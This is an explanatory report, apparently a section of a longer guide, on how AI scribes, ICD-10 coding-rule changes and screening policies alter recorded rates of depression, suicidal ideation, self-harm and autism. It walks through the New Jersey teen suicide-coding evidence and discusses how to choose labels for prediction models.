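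Aslim and colleagues found a much larger effect in their network, where 1,868 physicians gained access at different times. They report about 20% more work RVUs (the part of an RVU that reflects the physician's own effort), five or six more visits a month and about three more visits a month billed at the two highest of five complexity levels. They describe the gain of 35 work RVUs a month as 21% of the earlier average of 226.8, but it is 15%. Six extra visits at the highest rate they quote, plus three visits moved up to that rate, would add about 21 work RVUs, so other services or errors in the estimate must account for the rest of the 35. They conclude that physicians delivered the more complex care they billed for, but they did not check this against recordings or charts.

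Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* is weaker evidence. The company compared insurance claims from 2018 and 2024 at six health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. The share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by 13 to 20 points for new patients. For established patients with mental and behavioural disorders, that share rose from 63.1% to 72.6% between 2021 and 2024.

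This before-and-after comparison has no control group and does not use the dates when each system adopted a scribe. New rules for choosing the billing level also took effect in 2021. In Trilliant Health's earlier work, the share of visits to US physicians' offices billed at the second-highest level for established patients rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023. Much of the rise at the six systems may therefore be unrelated to scribes.

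### More diagnoses

Recorded prevalence depends more on diagnoses than on billing levels, but the evidence on diagnoses is more limited. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, cite a Texas cancer practice where documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit with an AI scribe. They also cite a Virginia health system that recorded 14% more of the diagnoses that raise payments to insurers under Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare. The Virginia figure comes from the scribe's vendor.

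The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents US health insurers, examined tens of thousands of maternity admissions and found a sharp increase in codes for acute anaemia after blood loss without a matching rise in treatment, according to TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement*. Many of the patients given these codes never received a transfusion or other appropriate treatment. The association estimates the extra cost at $22 million for 2023–2024.

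The increase came as a sudden step at certain hospitals, which suggests that coding changed rather than mothers' health. The link to AI is less certain, because the association inferred it from hospitals' adoption of AI tools at the time. ACDIS's *AI scribes indicate a shift in coding intensity and reimbursement* quotes the association's vice president of clinical affairs blaming "AI-enabled coding", which may mean billing software rather than scribes. Insurers also have a financial interest in showing that hospitals overcharge.

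### Depression and trauma

The best evidence on mental health comes from Castro, McCoy and colleagues (2026), in *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use*. They compared 20,302 notes from yearly check-ups at two Massachusetts health systems, using four groups of patients matched on age, sex, race and earlier depression diagnoses. All the patients had completed the PHQ-9. A language model scored the symptoms in each note from 0 to 10 in six areas, including one covering fear, anxiety and loss.

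| | AI scribe | Human scribe | No scribe, same period | No scribe, year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note length (characters) | 13,629 | 16,252 | 7,932 | 7,489 |
| Score for fear, anxiety and loss | 2.05 | 1.79 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| PHQ-9 score of 10 or more | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Depression code in previous two years | 17% | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| Depression code at the visit | 9% | 12% | 12% | 11% |

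Notes written with an AI scribe described more symptoms but came with fewer depression codes, even though patients' questionnaire scores were the same. As scribes spread, an analyst counting codes might therefore conclude that depression was becoming rarer, while one using a language model to read the notes might think it was getting worse. Length doesn't fully explain the higher symptom scores of AI-scribed notes, since notes by human scribes were even longer but scored lower.

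Part of the gap in codes probably existed before the visit. Even after matching, fewer patients in the AI group had an earlier depression code, and this could explain up to about half of the difference. Castro and colleagues adjusted for this and still found that the odds of a depression code, an antidepressant prescription or a mental health referral were 17% lower than without a scribe. They suggest that automation may make clinicians less active. But prescriptions and referrals did not differ significantly between the groups, so clinicians may have treated depression just as often but coded it less. Clinicians who adopted scribes may also have already coded differently from the others, which the study could not check.

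This study compared visits and did not follow the same clinics as they adopted scribes, so it does not measure a change in recorded prevalence. No study appears to have measured whether scribes change how often trauma histories appear in the record.

There are only hints of how AI scribes might change what gets recorded. Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues interviewed eight psychiatrists in Dubai who had tried a scribe with actors playing patients (*Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, 2026). One said that not having to take notes left time to ask about trauma. If this happened in real clinics, recorded trauma would rise because more patients were asked.

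The scribe in that study also marked topics the psychiatrist had skipped as "not done". In a trauma field, such an entry would distinguish patients nobody asked from patients who said no, which most older records can't do. When a psychiatrist asked whether a patient could hear voices, the scribe wrote "denied auditory hallucinations". Explicit denials may therefore become more common in the record even if patients' answers stay the same. However, *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, a small survey of physicians and psychologists, suggests that concise AI notes may lose psychosocial detail, which could easily include a trauma history.

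### What scribes leave out

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. One AI model searched the notes for possible errors, and two models then tried to refute each one. At least one error survived in 31.3% of notes, and at least one omission in 15.4%. Two clinicians checked separate samples of the surviving errors. One upheld 20 of 21, and the other upheld all 12.

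Measured error rates in AI scribe notes depend heavily on how strict the reviewer is. When Fox and colleagues had the same model review a sample of possible errors, it confirmed 79.0% under lenient instructions and 9.3% under strict ones. Omissions made up 23.1% of errors in their audit and 54–86% in four earlier audits, and they argue that different review standards could account for a gap of this size. A clinic that audits its scribe every year therefore needs to keep the same reviewers and instructions, or the audit itself will create a false trend in error rates.

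Differences between products may affect prevalence estimates more than the overall error rate does. In 22 consultations, the clinician told the patient a working diagnosis but the note left it out, and all 22 notes came from the same product. A clinic that switched to or from that scribe could see a sudden change in recorded diagnoses. Products also record things that did not happen. Two of the three documented physical examinations for telephone consultations.

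Omissions are hard to catch. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that they put a particular burden on the reviewing clinician, who has to remember what is missing. Automated checkers also have trouble with omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight checkers on pairs of notes, one flawed and one clean. They gave the flawed note the worse score in 79–94% of pairs when the flaw was added or altered content, but in only 50–63% when it was an omission (guessing would give 50%).

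Clinicians also leave things out, so a trend depends on whether scribes omit more or less than clinicians did. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes on the same appointments. The AI notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5) and slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). The direction of the change may also vary by setting. AI-scribed notes were much longer than unscribed ones in Massachusetts primary care, but *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that emergency department notes were 690 characters shorter with a scribe.

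### How clinicians reword the drafts

Two preprints from the University of California, Irvine, compare AI drafts with the notes that clinicians signed. In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched 66,297 pairs of note sections for 251 words and phrases that can stigmatise patients. At least one of these terms appeared in 21.4% of draft sections and 24.0% of final sections. Clinicians added such language to 4,074 sections that had none and removed all of it from 2,371.

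The word list is crude. "Control", which often refers to blood pressure or blood sugar, made up more than a third of the matches in the drafts. The terms clinicians added most often, "states" and "apparently", can signal doubt about a patient's account but are often neutral.

The same group's *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) looked at expressions of uncertainty in 62,811 pairs of sections. Where clinicians replaced part of a draft, they introduced hedging in 4,803 sections and removed it in 3,135. But the replacement text was also longer. Dividing the number of hedging terms by the average word counts gives about 2.9 per 100 words before editing and 3.0 after, so most of the increase in hedging came from the added length. The edits still shifted the meaning somewhat, making 3,440 sections less certain and 2,516 more certain. The most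 common substitution was "possibly" for "likely".

Such edits affect any program that extracts diagnoses from text. If the program counts "likely depression" as a case but not "possibly depression", a change in clinicians' editing habits will change the recorded prevalence. Neither preprint includes notes written without AI, so they can't show whether signed notes became more stigmatising or more cautious after clinicians began using AI scribes.

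### Three explanations for a rise

Diagnoses or billing may rise after a clinic adopts scribes because notes now include conditions that clinicians had always dealt with but not written down. This raises *s*, the share of true cases that reach the record. Codes may also exaggerate what happened, which raises *f*, the share of non-cases recorded as cases. Or clinicians may be using the time they save to ask about and treat more problems, which can also raise *s* because patients disclose more when clinicians ask more.

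| Evidence | Fuller recording | Inflated coding | More care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings of visits | Support the codes, and clinicians cover the same topics as before | Often do not support the codes | Support the codes, and clinicians cover more topics |
| Test or questionnaire results of newly coded patients | Confirm the condition | Often do not confirm it | Confirm the condition |
| Tests, prescriptions and referrals | Little change | Little change | Rise |

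Treatment data alone can't distinguish fuller recording from inflated coding. In the maternity cases, some untreated women may have had mild anaemia that doctors previously left uncoded. Blood test results would show how many of the coded women were anaemic, and whether anaemia had become more common among all women who gave birth. For depression, PHQ-9 scores from every patient could do the same.

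Dai and colleagues recommend random audits that compare recordings of visits with signed notes. These audits can expose codes that the conversation does not support, but auditors also need recordings from before the scribe was introduced to distinguish fuller documentation from an increase in care. A clinic could get these earlier recordings, with patients' consent, by recording visits for a few weeks before it gives clinicians any drafts.

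### What to store with each note

Much of this evidence disappears unless a clinic decides to keep it. In the network that Aslim and colleagues studied, recordings and transcripts are deleted after 30 days. An analyst who wants to interpret the records later needs at least the following:

- **Whether the clinician used a scribe at that visit.** A list of clinicians with access is not enough, since Rotenstein and colleagues could confirm that only 32% of those with access used a scribe for at least half of their notes. Castro and colleagues identified AI-scribed visits from the statement of patient consent in the note, which could help with older records but misses any visit where nobody wrote one.
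- **The product, version and note template.** Fox and colleagues could not get a version number from any of the three scribes. Where the vendor will not supply one, the clinic can store the date of each draft and ask for the dates of updates. Abridge gives new versions to a small group of clinicians first, so two colleagues may be using different versions on the same day.
- **The draft beside the signed note.** The pair shows whether the scribe or the clinician introduced a diagnosis. It also shows whether the clinician used the draft at all. At Irvine, about a third of the drafted sections had no text in the final note.

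Marking diagnoses that the scribe copied from earlier records also helps, because a copied diagnosis is not new evidence that the patient still has the condition. The same labels let developers find AI-written notes before they retrain a model on them.

### Staggered adoption

Clinics adopt scribes at different times, so their records can differ even when their patients are alike. Suppose that true prevalence rises from 20% in 2023 to 22% in 2024 at two clinics of equal size, and that neither records any false cases. Both record 45% of true cases in 2023. In 2024, clinic A adopts a scribe, which raises the share of true cases it records to 57%. Clinic B does not adopt one and still records 45%.

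| | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True prevalence, both clinics | 20% | 22% | × 1.10 |
| Recorded prevalence, clinic A | 9.0% | 12.5% | × 1.39 |
| Recorded prevalence, clinic B | 9.0% | 9.9% | × 1.10 |
| Recorded prevalence, clinics combined | 9.0% | 11.2% | × 1.25 |

The combined records overstate the rise, and a model that uses the clinic as a feature would predict higher risk for patients at clinic A. But the difference between the clinics also provides a natural experiment. Dividing the change at clinic A by the change at clinic B shows that the scribe raised recorded prevalence by just over a quarter. The division cancels out the effects of events that affect both clinics equally, such as a new national coding rule.

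The comparison works only if the two clinics would otherwise have followed the same trend. That is doubtful when clinicians volunteer, as they did at UCSF and at four of the five health systems in the JAMA study. Aslim and colleagues studied a better setting, because physicians did not know in advance exactly when they would get access. An analyst should check that trends were similar before adoption. Clinicians should also be grouped by the date they got access rather than by how much they used the scribe, since the heaviest users may differ from the rest.

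The best controls are clinics that do not have a scribe yet. Clinics that adopted one earlier may still be changing. In the network Aslim and colleagues studied, for example, physicians became more likely to keep the AI note over their first year with the scribe. Nearly all of those physicians had used the scribe within 14 months, so there can be little time to make comparisons with clinics that don't have one.

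Even a good natural experiment measures the scribe's total effect on the record, including any conditions found because clinicians had more time to ask. Random assignment would address the problem of volunteers, but it would still measure this total effect. Fox and colleagues cite a randomized trial of two scribes that covered 48,349 visits but measured physicians' experience. Counting the depression codes and trauma histories in each arm of a similar trial would show how much a scribe changes their recorded prevalence.

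## Testing whether a recorded rise is real

Because a matching date is weak evidence, deciding between a recording change and a real rise in illness takes checks on which the two would give different results. A sensible order starts with the checks that need only the records themselves:

1. **Timing.** Does the rise begin when practice changed?
2. **Reach.** Does it appear only among the patients, codes and hospitals that the change affected?
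3. **Harder outcomes.** Did deaths, serious injuries or other outcomes that leave less room for choice in recording rise as well?
4. **Surveys.** Does a survey that asks a random sample the same questions each time show the same rise?
5. **Severity.** Are the additional cases milder than the earlier ones?

If a rise comes entirely from recording, it should start when screening or charting changed and appear only where it changed, while survey results and outcomes such as death stay flat. Severity is harder to interpret. Milder cases suggest wider screening, but severity would stay the same if clinicians only relabelled the same patients.

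### Suicide-related visits in New Jersey

Corredor-Waldron and Currie analysed hospital admissions and emergency visits by 10- to 18-year-olds in New Jersey from 2008 to 2019, excluding those for pregnancy and childbirth. They counted a visit as suicide-related if it had a code for self-harm, a suicide attempt or suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide). Throughout the period, at least 90% of the state's children had health insurance, so the insurance expansions that changed which adults came to hospital should have had less effect on which children came.

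| Visits per 10,000 teenagers | 2009–10 | 2014–15 | 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any suicide-related code | 36.4 | 50.3 | 75.6 |
| Suicidal ideation | 23.2 | 37.0 | 61.9 |
| Self-harm or attempt without an ideation code (by subtraction) | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.7 |
| Mood disorder as main diagnosis | 76.9 | 98.9 | 99.0 |
| Share of these with ideation as a secondary diagnosis | 17% | 21% | 32% |
| Other mental disorder as main diagnosis | 139.7 | 140.4 | 151.7 |
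| Share of these with ideation as a secondary diagnosis | 3.8% | 4.1% | 8.2% |

Teenagers' suicide-related hospital visits rose by 50% between 2014–15 and 2018–19. Suicidal thoughts accounted for 24.9 of the 25.3 extra visits per 10,000, while self-harm stayed flat. The number of visits for mood disorders, such as depression, didn't change either. Hospitals were seeing about as many teenagers with mood disorders as before but recording suicidal thoughts in far more of them.

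The earlier rise, between 2009–10 and 2014–15, looks different because mood-disorder visits themselves rose by 29%, while the share with an ideation code rose by 22%. A change in how hospitals coded ideation could not explain the extra mood-disorder visits, so the two periods need separate tests.

### Girls and boys after the 2011 guidelines

In August 2011, the US health department published guidelines that recommended yearly depression screening for women and for girls from age 12. Insurers had to cover this screening without charge in plan years starting on or after 1 August 2012. Boys had only the 2009 recommendation for all adolescents, which did not say how often to screen. If the guidelines caused the rise, diagnoses should have grown faster among girls than among boys.

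Corredor-Waldron and Currie tested this on 2.6 million visits from 2008 to 2015. Their regression adjusted for age, race, insurance, neighbourhood, hospital, year and month, and estimated

(girls after − girls before) − (boys after − boys before)

Comparing girls with boys cancels out anything that affected both sexes equally. Before 2012, 3.5% of girls' visits and 2.0% of boys' visits had a mood disorder diagnosis, a gap of 1.5 percentage points. By 2013, the gap had grown to 2.7 points. The gap for suicidal ideation grew from 0.22 points to 0.69. (The paper gives the new gap as 0.47, but that is the size of the increase.) In 2012, the ideation gap had widened by only 0.29 points, which fits the timing of a rule that took effect late that year.

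Some of the growth came from girls who returned to hospital. When Corredor-Waldron and Currie counted only each patient's first visit in a year, the 2013 increase in the ideation gap was 0.30 points instead of 0.47.

The comparison can't separate screening from a real decline in girls' mental health, because either would widen the gap. The study had no direct measure of how many girls or boys clinicians screened, but it included an indirect check using a code for psychiatric examinations that find no disorder. More screening should have produced more of these examinations, but there was no significant increase. The code is rare, so this is only weak evidence against the screening explanation.

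Later recommendations from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which should mainly have added boys, had no visible effect. Corredor-Waldron and Currie suggest that insurers had no strong obligation to pay, but in their own list of regulations they describe the 2010 health law as covering preventive services recommended by the academy. Screening is therefore a plausible cause of the rise after 2011, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that coding changed after 2016.

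### What the October 2016 rule says

ICD-10-CM, the US version of ICD-10, has notes that generally bar coders from combining certain codes ("Excludes1") or allow them to do so ("Excludes2"). Codes R40 to R46 cover symptoms of mood, thinking and behaviour, including suicidal ideation. When hospitals began using ICD-10 in October 2015, an Excludes1 note applied to combining these codes with the codes for mental disorders. DecisionHealth's *New ICD-10-CM release helps fill in the diagnosis coding blanks* confirms that this became an Excludes2 note on 1 October 2016.

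The names are confusing, but CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, defines them:

- **Excludes1** means that coders should never use the two codes together, unless the conditions are unrelated.
- **Excludes2** means that a patient may have both conditions, and that using both codes is acceptable "when appropriate".

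The 2016 change therefore allowed coders to add ideation to a diagnosis such as depression. Corredor-Waldron and Currie describe it as a directive, and NC State's press release, *Study Sheds Light on Increased Reports of Suicidal Behavior in Teens*, says the new rules required it, but neither description matches the official definition. Hospitals did have a reason to add the code, since extra secondary diagnoses often bring higher payments.

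Hospitals also may not have followed the old note strictly. Advice from CDC (2015) let coders combine the codes during the first year only if the symptom was unrelated to the mental disorder, such as dizziness in a patient with bipolar disorder, so suicidal thoughts caused by depression would not qualify. If hospitals had followed this advice, ideation codes on mental health visits should have dropped sharply until October 2016, but the yearly figures show no such drop.

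Many hospitals were already coding ideation alongside mental disorders before the 2016 change. In New Jersey in 2014–15, a period mostly under ICD-9, 26.2 of the 29.9 secondary ideation diagnoses per 10,000 were on visits with a mental disorder as the main diagnosis. This conflicts with Choi and colleagues' statement that hospitals could not add ideation to a mental disorder under ICD-9, and it means the note did not bring back an old restriction. The 2016 change may have worked mainly by prompting hospitals to train their staff.

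### Testing the October 2016 change

ICD-10 and the revised note arrived a year apart, which makes it possible to test them separately. If ICD-10 itself raised ideation codes, the increase should appear in 2016. If the revised note did, most of it should appear from 2017. Corredor-Waldron and Currie compared visits for mental disorders with all other visits, using 2.2 million visits from 2013 to 2019. The table gives the change since 2013–15 in the share with ideation as a secondary diagnosis, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors:

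| Main diagnosis | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood disorder | +2.5 (−3.8 to 8.9) | +7.4 (−0.1 to 15.0) | +11.8 (3.4 to 20.1) | +11.5 (2.2 to 20.8) |
| Other mental disorder | +0.2 (−1.2 to 1.5) | +2.9 (0.8 to 4.9) | +4.5 (1.9 to 7.0) | +4.2 (1.4 to 6.9) |

By 2018, the share had grown by 58% for mood disorders and had about doubled for other mental disorders, relative to the earlier difference from other visits. The timing fits the revised note better than the switch to ICD-10. The timing is less precise than the paper suggests, though, because the 2017 increase for mood disorders is only borderline significant. That increase also shrinks from 7.4 percentage points to 3.3 when only each patient's first visit of the year is counted.

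In the same regression, self-harm among teenagers with mental disorders did not change significantly. If many more of them had become suicidal, self-harm would probably have risen too. Falling stigma is also a poor explanation for such a sharp rise in codes for suicidal ideation, because stigma falls gradually.

However, DecisionHealth counts 1,974 new codes and thousands of changes to coding instructions that took effect on the same day in October 2016. The case for attributing the rise to this particular note is that the rise occurred in the combination of codes the note covered.

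### Which patients and hospitals changed most

The increase in ideation codes was uneven. Corredor-Waldron and Currie looked at visits with a mental disorder as the main diagnosis and ideation as a secondary one:

- **Sex.** Both sexes had increases, but girls' were larger. The extra increase among girls averaged 25% of their earlier rate in 2012–2016 and 42% in 2017–2019.
- **Race.** White teenagers had the largest increase and Black teenagers the smallest, even within the same hospitals. The gap reached about 41% by 2018.
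- **Insurance.** There was no increase among patients who paid for themselves. They were a small group, and the difference was only marginally significant.
- **Type of hospital.** Hospitals with psychiatric units used the code more throughout, and their lead grew sharply between 2016 and 2017.

The difference between hospitals supports the explanation that recording changed. Patients in a crisis usually go to the nearest hospital, and the distance they travelled did not change significantly, so a real rise should have appeared at other hospitals too. A change in recording could have produced the difference if specialist staff adopted the new practice faster. But this evidence is not strong, because the differences between hospitals for 2012–2019 were not significant when tested together.

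Suicide-related visits rose much more among teenagers than among adults, even though the coding note applied to patients of every age. This difference may reflect a real rise among teenagers, but Corredor-Waldron and Currie note that newly insured adults may have diluted the adult rates.

The racial gap also means one correction factor would not work for every group. If Black teenagers had suicidal thoughts as often as White teenagers with similar diagnoses, hospitals missed more of their cases in 2018. A model trained on ideation codes could then underestimate Black teenagers' risk.

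### Self-harm and deaths

Self-harm codes leave less room for choice than ideation codes, but changes in recording can still affect them. In the ten health systems described earlier, recorded self-harm rose by about half when they adopted ICD-10. New Jersey had no such jump. Its hospitals may already have recorded intent well, or better recording may have hidden a real fall, but neither explanation suggests that self-harm was rising.

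Youth suicide deaths in New Jersey showed no clear trend, but the numbers were so small that a moderate rise could easily go unnoticed. The rate at ages 10 to 18 was 2.9 per 100,000 in 2014, or roughly 30 deaths a year. Chance alone could move that count by about a third in either direction.

The US suicide rate did rise between 2007 and 2017, from 6.7 to 11.8 per 100,000 at ages 15 to 19 and from 0.9 to 2.5 at ages 10 to 14. Corredor-Waldron and Currie suggest that New Jersey's strict gun laws kept its rate low. If so, the state's suicide rate is a poor measure of distress, because a suicidal teenager there is less likely to have access to a gun.

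The national follow-up by Choi and colleagues shows that only some of the New Jersey findings hold elsewhere. From 2006 to 2021, emergency visits with a suicidal ideation code at ages 10 to 19 rose by 459%, while self-harm visits rose by 71% and suicides by 66%. The rise in ideation visits is so much larger than the other two that changes in recording probably inflated it across the country. The flat trend in self-harm visits was limited to the Northeast, where they stayed fairly level until 2019. In the other three regions, they rose roughly in parallel with suicides.

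### The case for a real rise among girls

The most direct reply to the New Jersey study is *The Girls Are Not Alright*, published in After Babel, a newsletter that blames smartphones and the loss of free play for a decline in young people's mental health. It relies on hospital admissions for self-harm, which require a clinician to judge that a patient needs to stay in hospital. It reports that US admissions had risen by 518% among girls aged 10 to 14 since 2007–08, and by 91% among those aged 15 to 19 since 2007–09.

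Admissions among girls aged 10 to 19 grew by an average of 2,224 a year from 2010 to 2015 and by 614 a year from 2016 to 2020, so most of the growth came before the new coding system could have had much effect. Admissions fell among women over 30. After Babel also reports that self-harm episodes rose from about 2010 among adolescents, especially girls, in Canada, the UK, Australia and New Zealand, which American insurance and coding rules cannot explain.

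This is good evidence against treating the whole national rise as an artefact, but it does not contradict the main New Jersey finding, which is about ideation codes. The exact timing is uncertain because the series for younger girls has no admissions data for 2009 to 2012. Another wrong figure in the reply is the 66% increase in child admissions with suicide or self-injury as the main diagnosis. These admissions rose 51%, from 11,889 in 2009 to 17,997 in 2019.

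Recorded self-harm also rose among girls in British general practice between 2003 and 2018. Cybulski and colleagues found that the rate per 10,000 girls went from 7 to 30 at ages 10 to 12 and from 58 to 117 at ages 13 to 16. Greater willingness to tell a doctor could explain part of the increase.

### Checking diagnosis rates against surveys

The UK's child mental health surveys of 1999, 2004 and 2017 assessed random samples, and they cover much the same years as the study by Cybulski and colleagues:

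| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Children aged 5 to 15 with any mental illness, by survey, 1999–2017 | × 1.15 |
| New anxiety records in general practice, 2003–2018 | × 3.5 |
| New depression records | × 2.4 |
| New autism records | × 2.4 |
| New eating disorder records | × 1.3 |

If anxiety and depression really grew only as fast as mental illness overall, the chance that a case was recorded would have had to triple for anxiety (3.5/1.15) and double for depression (2.4/1.15). That is possible, since general practice records have missed most young people with these conditions.

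But the surveys estimate how many children have any mental illness at one time, while the practices counted first records of particular conditions. Anxiety could have risen faster than the total if other disorders became less common. The survey comparison also stops at age 15, so it leaves out ages 17 to 19, when recorded rates of depression were highest. Cybulski and colleagues conclude that most of the increase probably came from previously unidentified need, but they point out that suicides at ages 15 to 19 rose in England and Wales between 2009 and 2017. The most likely explanation is a modest real rise in illness together with a large rise in help-seeking and recording.

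American surveys are less helpful. Choi and colleagues found only one suited to tracking trends in young people's mental health, the Youth Risk Behavior Survey of high school students, whose suicide questions have stayed the same since the 1990s. About 10% of its respondents report a suicide attempt, which is 17 times the rate of emergency visits for self-harm. Students may count events that never lead to medical care, so the survey and the hospital data can show different trends. The National Survey on Drug Use and Health has better diagnostic questions, but its designers changed it in 2002, 2015 and 2020.

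A series must also come from a single source. The review *Autism Spectrum Disorder* gives three US estimates of autism for 2022: 19.1 per 1,000 from special education records, 20.2 from Medicaid claims and 33.2 from a national children's health survey. An analyst who used education records for an early year and the survey for a later one would find a 74% rise even if neither source's figures had changed.

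### Whether the extra cases are milder

Because wider screening tends to add milder cases, average severity can fall even if nobody's illness has changed. Counting severe cases shows more than the average does. As an invented example, suppose a clinic records 100 cases of depression in one year, of which 30 are severe, and 160 cases a few years later:

| Later severe cases | Share severe | Likely reading |
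|---|---|---|
| 30 | 19% | The clinic is finding more mild cases |
| 48 | 30% | Severe depression has risen as fast as the total |
| 38 | 24% | Severe depression has risen, but more slowly |

The test needs a measure of severity that did not change with recording practice, such as treatment in intensive care or the PHQ-9 score at diagnosis. Billing levels and the number of diagnoses per visit are unsuitable because payment rules affect both. Hospital admission is better, but it depends on the supply of beds. During a shortage, hospitals may turn away patients they would once have admitted, which hides a real rise in severe illness.

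New Jersey's data contain no severity score. The closest substitute is the number of self-harm visits without an ideation code for every 100 visits with one, which fell from 36 in 2014–15 to 22 in 2018–19. The fall could mean that hospitals had started coding suicidal thoughts in teenagers that they previously left uncoded, but a real increase in suicidal thoughts that did not lead to self-harm would also lower the ratio.

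### Estimating how much recording explains

Recording and illness often change together, so it helps to estimate how much each contributed to a rise. A well-known estimate comes from Denmark, where national registers follow the whole population. Recorded autism prevalence there rose by 400% between 1995 and 2010, according to *Diagnostic inflation in autism spectrum disorder*. The review cites a 2015 study by Hansen and colleagues, which attributed about 60% of the increase to changes in reporting practices alone.

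A 400% increase means that the later figure is five times the earlier one. If 60% of that increase came from reporting, the rest would still be a 2.6-fold rise:

1 + 4 × (1 − 0.60) = 2.6

The same formula gives an unexplained rise of 3.4-fold if reporting changes explain 40% of the increase and 1.8-fold if they explain 80%. So they can explain a large share of the increase and still leave a large rise unexplained. Reporting changes that almost doubled the recorded rate (5/2.6 = 1.9) would account for 60% of the increase.

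The remaining 2.6-fold rise may not be a rise in autism itself. The review lists other causes, including wider diagnostic categories, lower stigma, incentives to diagnose and better detection in women and minorities, and describes the biological part of the rise as modest. An estimate like the Danish one accounts only for the reporting changes that the researchers included in their model.

### Dismissing a real rise

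A rise can be partly real even when a recording change has inflated it. Choi and colleagues list many such changes and still think that child mental health has been getting worse, though more slowly than the visit counts suggest. Corredor-Waldron also says in the NC State release that there is a mental health crisis among children.

A recorded trend can even be the opposite of the real one. US emergency visits by young people with any mental health diagnosis fell during 2020 and 2021, but youth suicides rose in all four regions of the country between 2019 and 2021. An analyst who relied on the visit count would have concluded that young people's mental health was improving.

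Treating an artefact as an epidemic can misdirect money and lead a developer to build a false trend into a model, while dismissing a real rise can leave patients without care. When the checks disagree, the analyst should report the contributions of both the artefact and the real rise, and keep looking for evidence that would separate them.

### Stating a mixed verdict

A verdict is most useful when it gives a range and the assumptions behind it. For New Jersey, an analyst can estimate how many suicide-related visits there would have been in 2018–19 if hospitals had coded ideation as often as in 2014–15:

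- Mood disorders: 99.0 visits × 20.6% = 20.4 with ideation
- Other mental disorders: 151.7 visits × 4.1% = 6.3 with ideation

That makes 26.7 per 10,000, compared with an actual figure of 44.4. More frequent coding would account for the difference of 17.7, or 70% of the 25.3 extra visits.

The result depends on two choices. The first is whether to account for the slow rise in the share with an ideation code before 2015, which might have continued at the same pace. The second is whether to correct the main diagnosis, since hospitals often listed ideation there when the rules put another of the patient's diagnoses first. Corredor-Waldron and Currie provide a version of their table with this correction.

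| Assumption | Extra visits due to coding | Rise that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Share with ideation would have kept rising at its earlier pace | 14.4 (57%) | 22% |
| Share would have stayed at its 2014–15 level | 17.7 (70%) | 15% |
| Share would have stayed level, with main diagnoses corrected | 20.4 (81%) | 10% |

The verdict could then read:

Suicide-related hospital visits among New Jersey teenagers rose by 50% between 2014–15 and 2018–19. More frequent coding of suicidal ideation probably accounts for 57% to 81% of the extra visits. That would leave a rise of 10% to 22%, which could reflect greater distress, more care-seeking or better detection. Visits for self-harm without an ideation code rose by 3%.

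This range depends on the assumption that the higher share of patients with an ideation code is a recording change. The flat self-harm figures and the pattern across hospitals support this assumption but do not prove it. If suicidal thoughts really became more common among teenagers with mental disorders, the true rise was larger than 22%.

The national conclusion from Choi and colleagues is harder to use. They report that recorded suicidal behaviours rose by 233% from 2006 to 2021, while the true rise in mental health disorders was "less than 30-50%". The two figures describe different outcomes, and the second gives a range for the upper limit but no lower limit. It is also below the 66% rise in suicides, although suicides could have risen faster than mental illness for reasons such as access to guns.

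Reading charts could narrow the New Jersey range. Reviewers would take a random sample of mood-disorder visits from 2015 and 2018, hide the dates and codes, and look for suicidal thoughts in the clinical notes. If these appeared equally often in both years, coding would explain the higher share. If they appeared more often in 2018, either more patients had such thoughts or more clinicians asked about them, so the reviewers would also need to count the notes in which patients denied having them.

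## Choosing what the model predicts and which inputs it uses

A model trained on diagnosis codes learns which patients receive a diagnosis and a code. If hospitals begin to code suicidal thoughts more often, as they probably did in New Jersey, a model that predicts the code will learn the change in coding along with any real change in the patients. Developers can limit this problem through their choice of label and features.

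### Possible labels

Most researchers use codes. Grothman, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Case Identification of Depression in Inpatient Electronic Medical Records*, reviewed 20 studies that identified depression from hospital records. Eighteen used diagnosis codes, and only nine checked their results by reading medical records. The main alternatives have different gaps:

| Label | What it measures | Who is missing | What can change it over time |
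|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis code | A clinician recognised the condition and coded it | Undiagnosed patients and those with only a symptom code | Screening, code versions, payment rules |
| Questionnaire score | What the patient reported on one day | Patients nobody screened, patients who hide symptoms | Coverage, choice of questionnaire, cut-off, openness |
| Treatment | A clinician prescribed a drug or made a referral | Untreated patients | Access to care, prescribing habits |
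| Chart review | What clinicians wrote down | Patients nobody asked, patients who did not tell | Note-writing habits, AI scribes, reviewers' instructions |
| Research interview | Whether the patient meets diagnostic criteria | People who decline or hide symptoms | Little, if the interview and the sampling stay the same |
| Death record | Death and its stated cause | Almost everyone with depression or trauma, since most do not die of it | Rulings on suicide, errors in matching records |

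Chart review finds many patients whom codes miss. In the review by Grothman and colleagues, one study that used only codes found 45% of the patients whose records indicated depression, and another that used only the free text of the notes found 87%. The two studies covered different hospitals, so part of the gap may come from differences between their patients. Neither percentage includes people whose depression nobody recorded.

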